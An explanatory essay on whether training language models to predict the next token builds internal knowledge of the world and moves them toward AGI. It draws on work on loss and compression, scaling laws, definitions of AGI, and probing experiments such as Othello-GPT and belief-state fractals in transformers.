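# Next-token prediction, internal world knowledge and the path to AGI

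## The claim, the training objective and the terms

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, or token. Developers train one by running it over a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, and slightly adjusting its internal numbers after each batch of predictions. This procedure is called next-token prediction, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all began with it. Developers don't teach the network geography or physics as separate subjects, but the finished models can answer questions about both. Some researchers conclude that a model which predicts text well must have picked up knowledge of the world the text describes, and that this knowledge is a real step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. Others think the models are only skilled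 at imitation, or that the kind of knowledge they have does not lead toward AGI.

### How a model learns to predict

Before training starts, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network is usually a transformer, a design from 2017. It turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and further calculations transform each vector separately. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes this as a set of parallel streams, one per token, which every layer reads from and writes to. At the end, the network computes a score for each entry in the vocabulary. A standard formula called the softmax converts the scores to probabilities by raising the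 number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum.

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "She dropped the glass bottle on the concrete and it broke", and a model is predicting the word after "it". To keep the example small, suppose also that its vocabulary has only three entries, and that it gives a score of 1 to "broke", 1 to "bounced" and 0 to "sang". These scores convert to probabilities of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. The loss on this token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual next word, "broke", so it is −ln 0.42, or about 0.86. The loss would have been zero if the model had given "broke" a probability of 1, and about 4.6 if it had given it a probability of 0.01.

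Training then works backward from the loss to find which changes would have reduced it. For the scores the answer is simple. The score of the right token should rise in proportion to one minus its probability, and every other score should fall in proportion to its own probability. One full step of that kind moves the three scores to 1.58, 0.58 and −0.16. "Broke" now has a probability of 0.65, and the loss drops to 0.43. A real training run cannot set the scores directly, so it carries the same calculation back through the layers and changes the weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that produce the scores, by a tiny amount each. The quantity it tries to lower is the average over all N tokens in the corpus:

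L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and its probability depends on all the tokens before it. The formula has no term for bottles or for truth. It weights every token equally, whether the token is a comma or the name of a capital city, and whether the sentence is true or false. If a trained model gives "broke" a higher probability than "bounced", it does so because this lowered the loss on text about dropped glass.

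To write text, software picks a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. During pretraining, the model predicts each token from the real text before it, rather than from its own earlier output.

### From base model to product

All of this describes pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which produces a base model. A base model continues documents. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web.

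Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers first train it to imitate chosen answers, still using the next-token loss. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers and is trained to earn a reward for them rather than to match existing text. The reward can come from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer. Reasoning models, which OpenAI first released to the public with o1 in 2024, are trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, and much of their reward can come from checks such as whether a program passes its tests. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model as of September 2026, to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

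Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, point out that a modern system includes instructions and tools as well as a model, can act on its environment and may call other AI systems. They recommend that evaluators test the whole system, and admit that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the harness, the software that surrounds it. The harness can change scores substantially. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model on unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. Astra's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories.

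"It only predicts the next token" accurately describes how Astra produces output, one token at a time, but not how OpenAI trained it. After reinforcement learning, a token's probability reflects what earned reward as well as what people tend to write. Even for a pure base model, the phrase explains little about how the network makes its predictions. Millière and Buckner use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for restating what a network does, as token prediction or matrix multiplication, and treating the restatement as an account of its internal mechanisms.

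### Three claims that people run together

The knowledge claim is that pretraining builds internal knowledge of the world. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, makes this claim in a remark that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. He calls text a projection of the world, from which the network learns "a compressed, abstract, usable representation". Mitchell contrasts his view with that of researchers who attribute the models' success to approximate retrieval from a vast store of memorized text. *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, published in The Gradient, also rejects the claim, but argues that models more probably learn a bag of heuristics, which are rules that give right answers on many inputs without computing the situation that the text describes.

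The building-block claim is that internal world knowledge is part of what a general intelligence needs, and that later work can extend it. *From Tokens to States* (2026) treats language models as a special case of a wider class of world models, with a continuous path from one to the other. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, goes much further. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, he said at the launch of the Astra model that people may one day date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to Astra.

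The dead-end claim is that work on language models will never reach general intelligence. Yann LeCun believes this because text leaves out most of the physical world. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, believes it because the models stop learning when training stops.

These claims are less connected than they seem in the public debate. A person can accept that pretraining builds knowledge and still think next-token prediction cannot lead to AGI, for Sutton's reason or another. Joshua Tenenbaum (2026), a cognitive scientist, takes a position in between. He holds that language models are useful as models of human language processing, but that language alone is not enough for a thinking machine. Mitchell quotes LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning as writing that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". LeCun and Browning could be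 right about language alone without having shown anything about Astra, which learned partly from rewards and operates browsers and computers.

### Two definitions of AGI, two verdicts

Much of the disagreement about general intelligence comes from how it is defined. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from about a century of test results. Each of the ten abilities is worth ten points, and only a total of 100 counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from recent experience.

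The general knowledge scores are relevant to the building-block claim. GPT-4 already had 8 of the 10 points in 2023, and GPT-5 had 9. GPT-5's total score was 30 points higher, and the other 29 points came from mathematics, reasoning, vision, hearing and other areas. GPT-4 had broad knowledge but still failed most of the test. We cannot tell from these scores whether the later gains would have been possible without that knowledge.

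Four scholars at the University of California San Diego (Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks) reach the opposite conclusion in a comment for *Nature*. They define general intelligence as breadth across domains together with strong performance within them. It need not be perfect, universal or humanlike, they argue, since no individual person is all of these. In the university's account, Erika Johnson describes increasing levels of evidence. The first is adequate conversation, the second is olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary discoveries, which few humans ever make. The four hold that frontier models have already reached the second level and therefore count as AGI. Their case rests on performance and does not need the knowledge claim. Bergen says that researchers lack a detailed account of how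 the abilities arose.

The two groups differ in how they treat a missing ability. Under the points system, a model with even one gap cannot reach 100. Chen and his co-authors count instant learning among the demands that no one makes of an individual human. Neither treatment is obviously right. A person who could form no new memories would be gravely impaired, but few of us would say they had no general intelligence.

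The points are also a year old, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model. ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, and as efficiently, has assessed a current model, Astra. With the fuller harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of game levels. ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the real world.

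### Facts, states and the effects of actions

"Knowledge of the world" needs the same care. Jacob Andreas's talk *Language Models as World Models* begins with a story from Eugene Charniak's doctoral thesis. Janet and Penny are shopping for presents for Jack. Janet suggests a top, but Penny tells her not to buy it because Jack already has one, then starts to say what he will do. A sensible ending is that Jack will make Janet return the new top.

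To work this out, a reader needs to know some facts, such as that a top is a toy, that one is usually enough and that shops accept returns. The reader must also track the state of the story, in which Jack already owns a top and Janet has not yet bought one. And the reader has to simulate buying a second top, which nobody has done, and infer the effect on Jack. A model could do well at one of these and badly at another. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a language model to predict how digital environments respond to an agent, separates them in a similar way. Predicting what a search engine will return draws on factual knowledge, while predicting a phone's screen after a tap requires reasoning about a state.

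The phrase "world model" has at least two meanings here. An internal world model is structure inside a predictor that tracks the state of whatever the text describes and how that state changes. If such structure exists, it arose because it lowered the loss, not because anyone put it there on purpose. An action-conditioned world model is a system that engineers train explicitly to predict the next state of an environment from its present state and an action. *From Tokens to States* gives the usual formal version: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a starting distribution over states, and a transition function T that takes a state and an action and returns a probability distribution over next states. An agent plans by querying T repeatedly to simulate a course of action before acting.

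The same paper shows that any language model of this type fits the scheme. The state is the text so far, the action is the choice of the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. The mathematics is sound, but it proves little about the world, because the rule for appending a token doesn't have to be learned. The language model learns only how to choose the token, and the formal embedding doesn't show whether that choice draws on a model of Jack and his top.

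*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that good prediction of text does not guarantee good prediction of consequences. One reason is that text mostly records what people chose to do. For example, strong chess players rarely make absurd moves, so a model trained on their games has little evidence about what follows one. The paper's remedy is further training on records of actions and their results.

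A system can also write a world model as code. In one setup where Astra could run code, ARC Prize saw it build game-state models, planners, and a script that checked its predictions against what the game then showed. This code contains an action-conditioned model that people can inspect outside the weights, but it doesn't reveal what pretraining had put inside them.

### Reading and changing a representation

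Behavior alone is a poor guide to what is inside a model. Millière and Buckner cite a 2023 finding that GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on stories that test whether one can follow another person's false belief. When a second researcher changed the stories slightly without changing the required inference, performance fell sharply. Much of the evidence on the knowledge claim therefore comes from examining the network's internals.

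Researchers study a model's representations, the vectors of numbers it computes for a given input. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the vector at some layer may encode which country the prompt is about. To test this, a researcher collects vectors from that layer for many sentences about many countries and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to name the country from the vector alone. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the vectors contain that information.

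Even if a probe can decode information from a model's activations, the model may not use that information. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, one could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. A probe trained to identify a country, for example, can also pick up on something that only happens to correlate with the country.

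An intervention tests whether the model uses a piece of information. The researcher runs the prompt "The capital of France is" and stores the model's internal activity, then runs "The capital of Germany is", which yields "Berlin". The researcher then runs the Germany prompt again, but replaces one component's activity with the stored activity from the France run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information about the country and the answer depends on it. Random damage could also stop the model from answering "Berlin", but it would be unlikely to produce "Paris". Another kind of intervention deletes information. The researcher trains a probe to detect the information in the model's internal vectors, removes whatever the probe relied on, and repeats until no simple probe works, then checks whether the model's performance has dropped.

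Philosophers usually add that a representation must be capable of being wrong, besides carrying the information and affecting behavior. For example, a model might read "The capital of Georgia, just north of Florida, is", compute a vector that marks the country in the Caucasus, and answer "Tbilisi". Its error makes sense only if the vector stands for something, in this case the wrong Georgia.

Swapping France for Germany tests a single stored fact. An internal world model would have to pass a harder test. If a researcher edited the state that the model tracks so that Janet owned the top instead of Jack, every later sentence that depends on the owner would have to change to match.

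## Why predicting text rewards knowledge of what the text describes

There is a mathematical argument that a model must capture facts about the world to minimize its loss, even though the training formula has no term for truth. The argument splits the loss into a part that no model can avoid and a part that comes from the model's errors.

### The loss of a perfect predictor

Suppose that in some large body of text, the words "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" 90% of the time and with "not" 10% of the time, as in "not Sydney". If nobody could tell in advance which word a given writer will use, the best a model can do is give "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "not" a probability of 0.1. Its average loss on that word, using base-2 logarithms, is then 0.47 bits. A model that gives "Canberra" 0.05 and "not" 0.95 has an average loss of 3.90 bits. More training could remove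 the extra 3.43 bits, but not the remaining 0.47, which come from the unpredictability of the writer's choice.

Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, state the general relation:

H(D, M) = H(D) + KL(D ‖ M)

Here D is the real distribution of texts and M is the model's. The left side, the cross-entropy, is the expected loss. H(D) is the entropy of the text, which is the loss a perfect predictor would still have. KL(D ‖ M) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over real texts of log₂(D(x)/M(x)). It is zero if the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Training cannot change the entropy, so it can reduce the loss only by reducing the divergence. Every regularity the model misses adds to the divergence, whether it concerns spelling, grammar or the capital of Australia.

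When the next word is "Canberra", raising its probability from 0.05 to 0.9 reduces the loss on that word by log₂(0.9/0.05), or 4.17 bits. If this happens once in 10 million tokens, the average loss falls by only about 0.0000004 bits per token, too little to notice on a chart of the training run. But a corpus of 10 trillion tokens contains a million such cases, so the total loss falls by about half a megabyte. Training on each case raises the score of "Canberra" a little, so even a fact this rare has a million chances to change the weights.

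But the divergence measures distance from what people write, and people are sometimes wrong. If a fifth of writers thought Australia's capital was Sydney, a perfect predictor with no information about the writer would give "Sydney" about a fifth of the probability. If the context indicated the kind of writer, it could do better by giving "Sydney" less probability in a geography textbook and more in a careless forum post. Low loss therefore requires knowing both the fact and who tends to get it wrong.

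### A predictor is also a compressor

We can restate this in terms of file sizes. Arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s, turns any next-token predictor into a program that shrinks text without losing any of it. The coder divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per possible token, each as wide as the model's probability for that token. It keeps the segment for the token that actually comes next, divides that segment in the same way, and repeats this until the text ends. Then it stores the shortest binary number that identifies the final segment.

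Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, use a model's predictions to encode the four letters "AIXI" as a binary number between 0 and 1. The model gives A a probability of 0.45, so A gets the segment from 0 to 0.45. Within that segment, I gets the part from 0.09 to 0.36. The last two letters narrow the segment further, and the coder needs seven binary digits, 0101010, to identify it. A receiver with the same model can recover the letters in order by checking at each step which segment contains the number.

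The less likely a token is, the more it narrows the segment, and a narrower segment takes more bits to identify. The final width is the product of all the probabilities, so the number of bits is close to the sum of the losses. Mazor and colleagues put the overhead above that sum at no more than two bits for the entire text. Minimizing the loss therefore also minimizes the size of the file. For example, "Canberra" adds 0.15 bits to the file if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and 4.32 bits if the model gave it 0.05.

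A good compressor may not contain a good predictor. For example, each record in a file might list the product of two large primes, followed by the primes themselves. A compressor with access to the whole record can store only the primes and recompute the product later. A predictor that works from left to right gets the product first and would have to factor it to predict the primes. This example is adapted from *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). Mazor and colleagues prove that compressors can be converted into equally good predictors if they preserve the alphabetical order of their inputs. They also prove that the conversion can fail badly without this condition if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as most cryptographers believe they do.

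### Compression rates, with and without the model

Some researchers have long treated compression as a test of intelligence. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces text-compression tests to 1999 and mentions the Hutter Prize, which has rewarded people for compressing Wikipedia since 2006. Delétang and colleagues ran such a test on language models, including Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained mostly on text. They used three one-gigabyte files: English Wikipedia, patches of grayscale photographs, and recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. The last column adds the model's size to that of the compressed file.

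| Compressor | Wikipedia | Images | Speech | Wikipedia, counting the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion parameters | 11.3 | 62.2 | 24.9 | 211.3 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

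The largest model shrank Wikipedia to about a quarter of the size that gzip achieved. But its 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, far more than the one-gigabyte file being compressed. Storing knowledge in a model saves space only if there is enough text to compress. A corpus of 10 trillion tokens takes up 40 terabytes at roughly four bytes per token, and the same model would add only 0.35% of that. Prequential coding avoids sending the model at all. The sender transmits the training program, and the receiver trains an identical model on the text as it arrives. The size of the encoded text is then the loss added up over the training run.

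Chinchilla also beat PNG (58.5%), a format designed for images, and FLAC (30.3%), one designed for audio. The models processed the data in pieces of 2,048 bytes, and Delétang and colleagues attribute the result to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from earlier in its input without changing its weights. The result may therefore not be evidence of wide knowledge, since a model can predict the next pixel from its neighbors without knowing what the photograph shows.

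The link to knowledge is better supported for text. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) found that pretrained models that compressed outside text better also scored higher on tests of knowledge and reasoning. This correlation across models doesn't show which of the patterns behind the better compression were facts about the world.

### The detective novel

Sutskever, who calls text a projection of the world, argued this point with an example in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) dates the conversation to the day after GPT-4 launched. In Thompson's transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever asks Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and is about to name the criminal, and the model has to predict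 the name. Sutskever argues that a model that gets better at predicting such words must be getting better at understanding the story. He put it more generally in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, saying that to predict well is to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

His early evidence came from a small network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Before the first GPT, OpenAI trained this network and found a single neuron that tracked whether a review was favorable, although nobody had labeled the reviews. The evidence was modest because a review's adjectives usually make clear whether it is favorable, while identifying a murderer takes much more.

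The detective novel shows why knowledge helps prediction, but also how little it may help. If there are eight suspects, a model that considers them equally likely has a loss of three bits on the culprit's name, which is one word out of perhaps a hundred thousand. A model might also learn that the culprit in such books is rarely the first suspect or the obvious one. If that narrows the field to two equally likely suspects, the loss drops to one bit without the model having followed any clues. Solving the crime would then remove only that last bit.

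Finzi and colleagues point out that the book's author need not have solved anything, because she could choose the murderer first and then invent the clues. Predicting the text can therefore require an inference that writing it did not. To study this, they built small artificial worlds in which data are easy to produce but hard to predict.

In one of these, a program starts from a random row of 32 cells, each on or off, and applies a fixed rule four times. The model sees the starting row with some cells missing and has to predict the final row. The lowest possible loss is one bit for each missing cell. The models reached it, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with the number of missing cells. We would expect this if they kept track of every possible version of the missing cells and dropped each one that conflicted with the output so far. Such a record of possibilities is close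 to what theorists call a belief state.

In the other, easier world, a table of probabilities determines which of eight symbols follows which, and the models see only part of the table. They learned to use the visible part and to estimate the rest from the sequence. The program that generated the data has the whole table, so it never estimates anything.

These results answer a common objection, which Patel also raised with Sutskever, that a model trained to imitate people can at best match them. Predicting data can require abilities that the source of the data never used. But the experiments also suggest that when an inference is computationally hard, a model may not learn it with any realistic amount of computing, even if learning it would greatly lower the loss. This may be true of some murder mysteries, as it was of the row of 32 cells.

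### An ideal predictor that nobody can run

The theoretical limit of this line of thought is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It averages the predictions of every possible program, giving a program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so short programs count most. Programs that predict badly soon lose their influence. The method is attractive because, as Delétang and colleagues state, its total loss on any text exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most the length of that predictor's program.

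Suppose a billion-bit program contains all the facts and rules needed to predict human writing very well. Over 10 trillion tokens, Solomonoff induction would come within 0.0001 bits per token of that program, even though it started with no facts. In this idealized setting, predicting enough text leads to the knowledge the best program contains, or at least to predictions that are just as good.

No computer can carry out the procedure, because it includes every program and there is no general way to tell which programs will ever finish. Ordinary pretraining also differs from it by adjusting the weights of one fixed network in small steps instead of searching through programs, and its standard loss has no penalty for description length. Some researchers have nonetheless proposed language models as practical approximations of the procedure, but *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors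 Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects this comparison.

The knowledge a learner needs also depends on how much computing it has. Finzi and colleagues note that the shortest program for natural data might simulate the laws of physics, which no real machine could do at the necessary scale. A learner with limited computing has to find shortcuts. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that follow a simple rule. Applying the rule thousands of times is enough to predict the grid, but a learner that can't do that will do better by learning that certain clumps of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid and interact in regular ways when they collide. In a test with a similar but one-dimensional system, a network that predicted the final state directly appeared to learn more patterns of this kind as its computing increased. A second network, which could work through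 the intermediate steps, suddenly overtook it once it had enough computing to simulate the rule itself.

I think limited computing power is the best reason to expect language models to learn everyday concepts. A model cannot simulate the molecules in a dropped bottle to predict that it broke, but it can learn that glass is brittle and concrete is hard.

### How loss falls with size and data

Real training runs show how far the divergence falls in practice. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) credits Rosenfeld and colleagues in 2020 with the discovery that loss follows a regular curve as models and datasets grow, and Kaplan and colleagues with naming such curves scaling laws. In the usual form, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, also use, the loss of a model with p parameters trained on d tokens is

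L(p, d) = E + a/p^α + b/d^β

where researchers estimate E, a, b, α and β by fitting the curve to many training runs. The terms with p and d shrink as the model and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both, so it serves as an estimate of the entropy of the text, though only as good as the fit. If α were 0.3, ten times as many parameters would halve the term a/p^α, and the next halving would take ten times as many again.

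The constants matter because the compute needed for training is roughly proportional to p times d, and developers must decide how to divide it between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that parameters should grow much faster than data. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate, which meant that developers had trained many early models on too little text. Lourie and colleagues show that such estimates can easily go wrong. They trained small models with different settings, such as the size of each training step. With only four combinations of settings per model size, they could see no scaling law, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. The law describes well-tuned models, and a badly tuned model can perform much worse than the law predicts.

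We can't tell what a model has learned from a smooth fall in loss. A drop of 0.01 bits per token could come from learning about 24,000 facts as common as the one about Canberra, or from placing commas slightly better. An ability can also appear suddenly while the loss falls gradually. Suppose a calculation has a ten-token answer and every token must be right. If the probability of each correct token rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the loss per token falls from 1 bit to 0.15, but the chance of a fully correct answer jumps from 0.1% to 35%.

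Better measures of partial success remove some of these jumps, but some unpredictability remains. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier result that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale. Larger models do worse on some tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that realistic changes to the data, the task or the experimental setup can change the relation between loss and performance so much that the usual formula no longer fits.

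According to work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that Lourie and colleagues rely on, models trained on the same data that reach the same loss also have the same abilities, even if they differ in size or architecture. Loss is therefore informative about a model's abilities when we know its training data, but we can't predict from the loss what those abilities will be.

### Knowledge or shortcuts

The mathematics shows that a model with the right knowledge would have a lower loss. Whether real models have this knowledge also depends on what they learn through gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of the weights. A model could save the full 4.17 bits by linking the phrase "capital of Australia" to "Canberra", and still fail on "the city where Australia's parliament meets". A separate link for that second phrase could lower the loss a little more. A thousand narrow links might save nearly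 as many bits as one general piece of knowledge, so we can't tell from the loss alone which a model has learned.

A general solution works on wordings that the training text never contained and takes less room to store. These advantages matter more as the text becomes more varied and the model's capacity runs short. But training may reach the shallow solution first. In the experiment with the table of symbols, the models first combined the visible probabilities with a simple count of how often each symbol appeared, and only later learned to estimate the missing probabilities. By then the simple count had removed some of the loss, so the better method had less to gain.

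Finzi and colleagues also found a case in which higher loss went with better learning. They trained models on online chess games in two formats that contained the same information. One gave the moves and then the final position, and the other gave the final position first, so the model had to work out which moves had led to it. The second format was harder to predict, so the loss was higher. Yet after some further training, the models trained on it were just as good at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

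Millière and Buckner's warning about the Re-description Fallacy applies to Sutskever's argument as well as to skeptics who dismiss a model as a mere predictor. Sutskever has since become more cautious. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said current models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they have recovered the full reality behind the text.

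The argument also applies only to the parts of the world that are reflected in writing. Sutskever thinks this includes more than one might expect. He told Huang that text-only networks had learned that red is closer to orange than to blue, but that visual information enters text slowly and a model needs a great deal of text to learn it.

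## How prediction produces internal models of a hidden state

Board games are a clean test of the knowledge claim, because a list of moves determines the state of the board without stating it. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. A player therefore has to know the current colors of the discs to know which moves are legal, and a single move can change many of those colors.

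### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in Othello games. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, since the four central squares are full from the start. Nothing in the input indicated that the squares form a grid, that there are two players or that discs change color. They trained one version on about 110,000 championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

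On new games, the version trained on random play gave its highest probability to an illegal move 0.01% of the time. The championship version did so 5.17% of the time, and an untrained network 93.29%. To check for memorization, Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that begin with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict from the network's internal vectors whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which can only compute weighted sums of the numbers in a vector, got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% it got wrong on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, a small two-layer network, got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. The same probe got about 25% wrong on the untrained network, so training had evidently put the board into a form that the probe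 could read. If the probe had been working out the board by itself from a record of the moves, it would probably have done well on the untrained network too.

To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues kept the probe fixed and adjusted the network's internal vector in small steps until the probe's output was a board with one disc flipped. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers still received information about the original board. They then compared the legal moves on the edited board with the same number of the network's top predictions.

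Across 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the network's average number of errors per position, judged against the altered board, from 2.68 to 0.12. Errors included both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. Li and colleagues also tested 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the edits reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is stronger evidence because the network could not have learned the right moves for those boards by seeing them in games.

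### A simpler code for the board

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the version trained on random games. They found that a linear probe works almost perfectly when each disc is labeled "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and "yours" if it belongs to the opponent, rather than "black" or "white". The table gives each method's best accuracy at any layer.

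| Method | Labels | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the usual state of the square at that point in a game | Black, white, empty | 61.8 |
| Linear probe | Black, white, empty | 75.0 |
| Nonlinear probe | Black, white, empty | 98.7 |
| Linear probe | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6 |

A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's turns. To convert between color labels and these relative labels, a probe has to combine the disc's color with whose turn it is, which a weighted sum cannot do. The relative labels also suit the task because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players, so the network only has to learn it once.

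The linear code made the edits much simpler. Nanda and colleagues could flip a disc by adding a fixed vector at each layer, which left 0.10 errors per position. Erasing a disc left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 without the edit.

They found one result that did not fit. From about the middle of the game onward, the network sometimes identified all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable, and it did so more often as the board filled up. An empty square is more likely to be a legal move late in the game, so a simple rule about its neighbors may be enough to identify legal moves. Edits to the network's internal board still changed its predictions in these endgames as expected, with an average of 0.11 errors. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network contains several mechanisms that work in parallel. Later researchers have raised more serious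 doubts about how coherent its representation of the board is.

Chess models gave similar results. Toshniwal and colleagues found in 2021 that language models trained on chess games predict legal moves accurately and appear to track the pieces, though the researchers did not look for the board inside the network. Adam Karvonen's 2024 follow-up, *Emergent world models...*, reported findings like those for Othello, according to *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026).

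### Belief states

In Othello and chess, the moves so far determine the board exactly, but most text leaves the situation it describes partly uncertain. A reader of a detective novel may think the butler is probably guilty and change her mind a page later. The best a predictor can do is keep a probability for each possible situation and update them all with every token. This set of probabilities is the predictor's belief state.

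Suppose a machine has two hidden states, A and B. It prints a 1 with probability 0.9 when it is in A and 0.2 when it is in B, and otherwise prints a 0. An observer first thinks the two states are equally likely, then sees a 1. The chance of being in A and printing a 1 was 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the chance of being in B and printing a 1 was 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The probability of A is now 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82.

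If the machine also has a 10% chance of switching states after each symbol, the probability that it is in A for the next symbol is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1, or about 0.75. The observer should then expect another 1 with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2, or about 0.73.

A machine of this kind is called a hidden Markov model. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the whole update as

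η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the list of current probabilities, x is the symbol just seen, and each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that the machine prints x and moves from one particular state to another. **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the new values, and dividing by it makes them sum to 1. In the example, T⁽¹⁾ has the rows (0.81, 0.09) and (0.02, 0.18), and the formula again gives about 0.75 for A.

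The machine is always in one of two states, but the observer's belief about which one can take infinitely many values. Predicting the machine's output therefore takes more internal structure than generating it. A network that predicts well has to learn how the machine works and infer, from the symbols so far, which state the machine is probably in.

### A fractal inside a transformer

With three hidden states, a belief state is a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the center for complete uncertainty. Shai and colleagues used a machine called Mess3, which stays in the same state 90% of the time. Each state prints one of three letters 77% of the time and each of the other two 11% of the time. Seeing a letter moves every possible belief toward one corner, which shrinks the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy of itself. Different sequences of letters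 apply these moves in different orders, so the possible beliefs form a fractal of copies within copies.

Shai and colleagues tested this prediction by training a four-layer transformer on Mess3's output. They recorded its 64-number vectors for every possible input and used linear regression to find the plane that best matched the correct beliefs. The points on this plane closely resembled the predicted fractal. The pattern appeared gradually during training, and it remained when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they randomly reassigned the beliefs to different inputs, the regression placed every point near the center, so the method does not produce a fractal from unrelated data.

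A high probe score needs to be compared with the score from an untrained network, because even random weights preserve some record of recent tokens, and those tokens provide a lot of information about the hidden state. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), a study of sequences produced by interacting agents, used R² to measure how well a linear probe recovers belief states. R² is the share of the variation in the beliefs that the probe accounts for. It was already at least 0.83 before training and rose to at least 0.998 afterward.

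Shai and colleagues also showed that a network can keep information that is irrelevant to the next token. They used a process that outputs two random bits, followed by a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and then starts again. Suppose one observer knows that a new group of three is about to begin, and another knows that the first bit of a group was 0. Both should give the next bit even odds. After seeing that bit, the second observer can predict the following one with certainty, while the first still can't. A network that treated the two situations alike would have the same loss on the next bit but a higher loss on the one after it.

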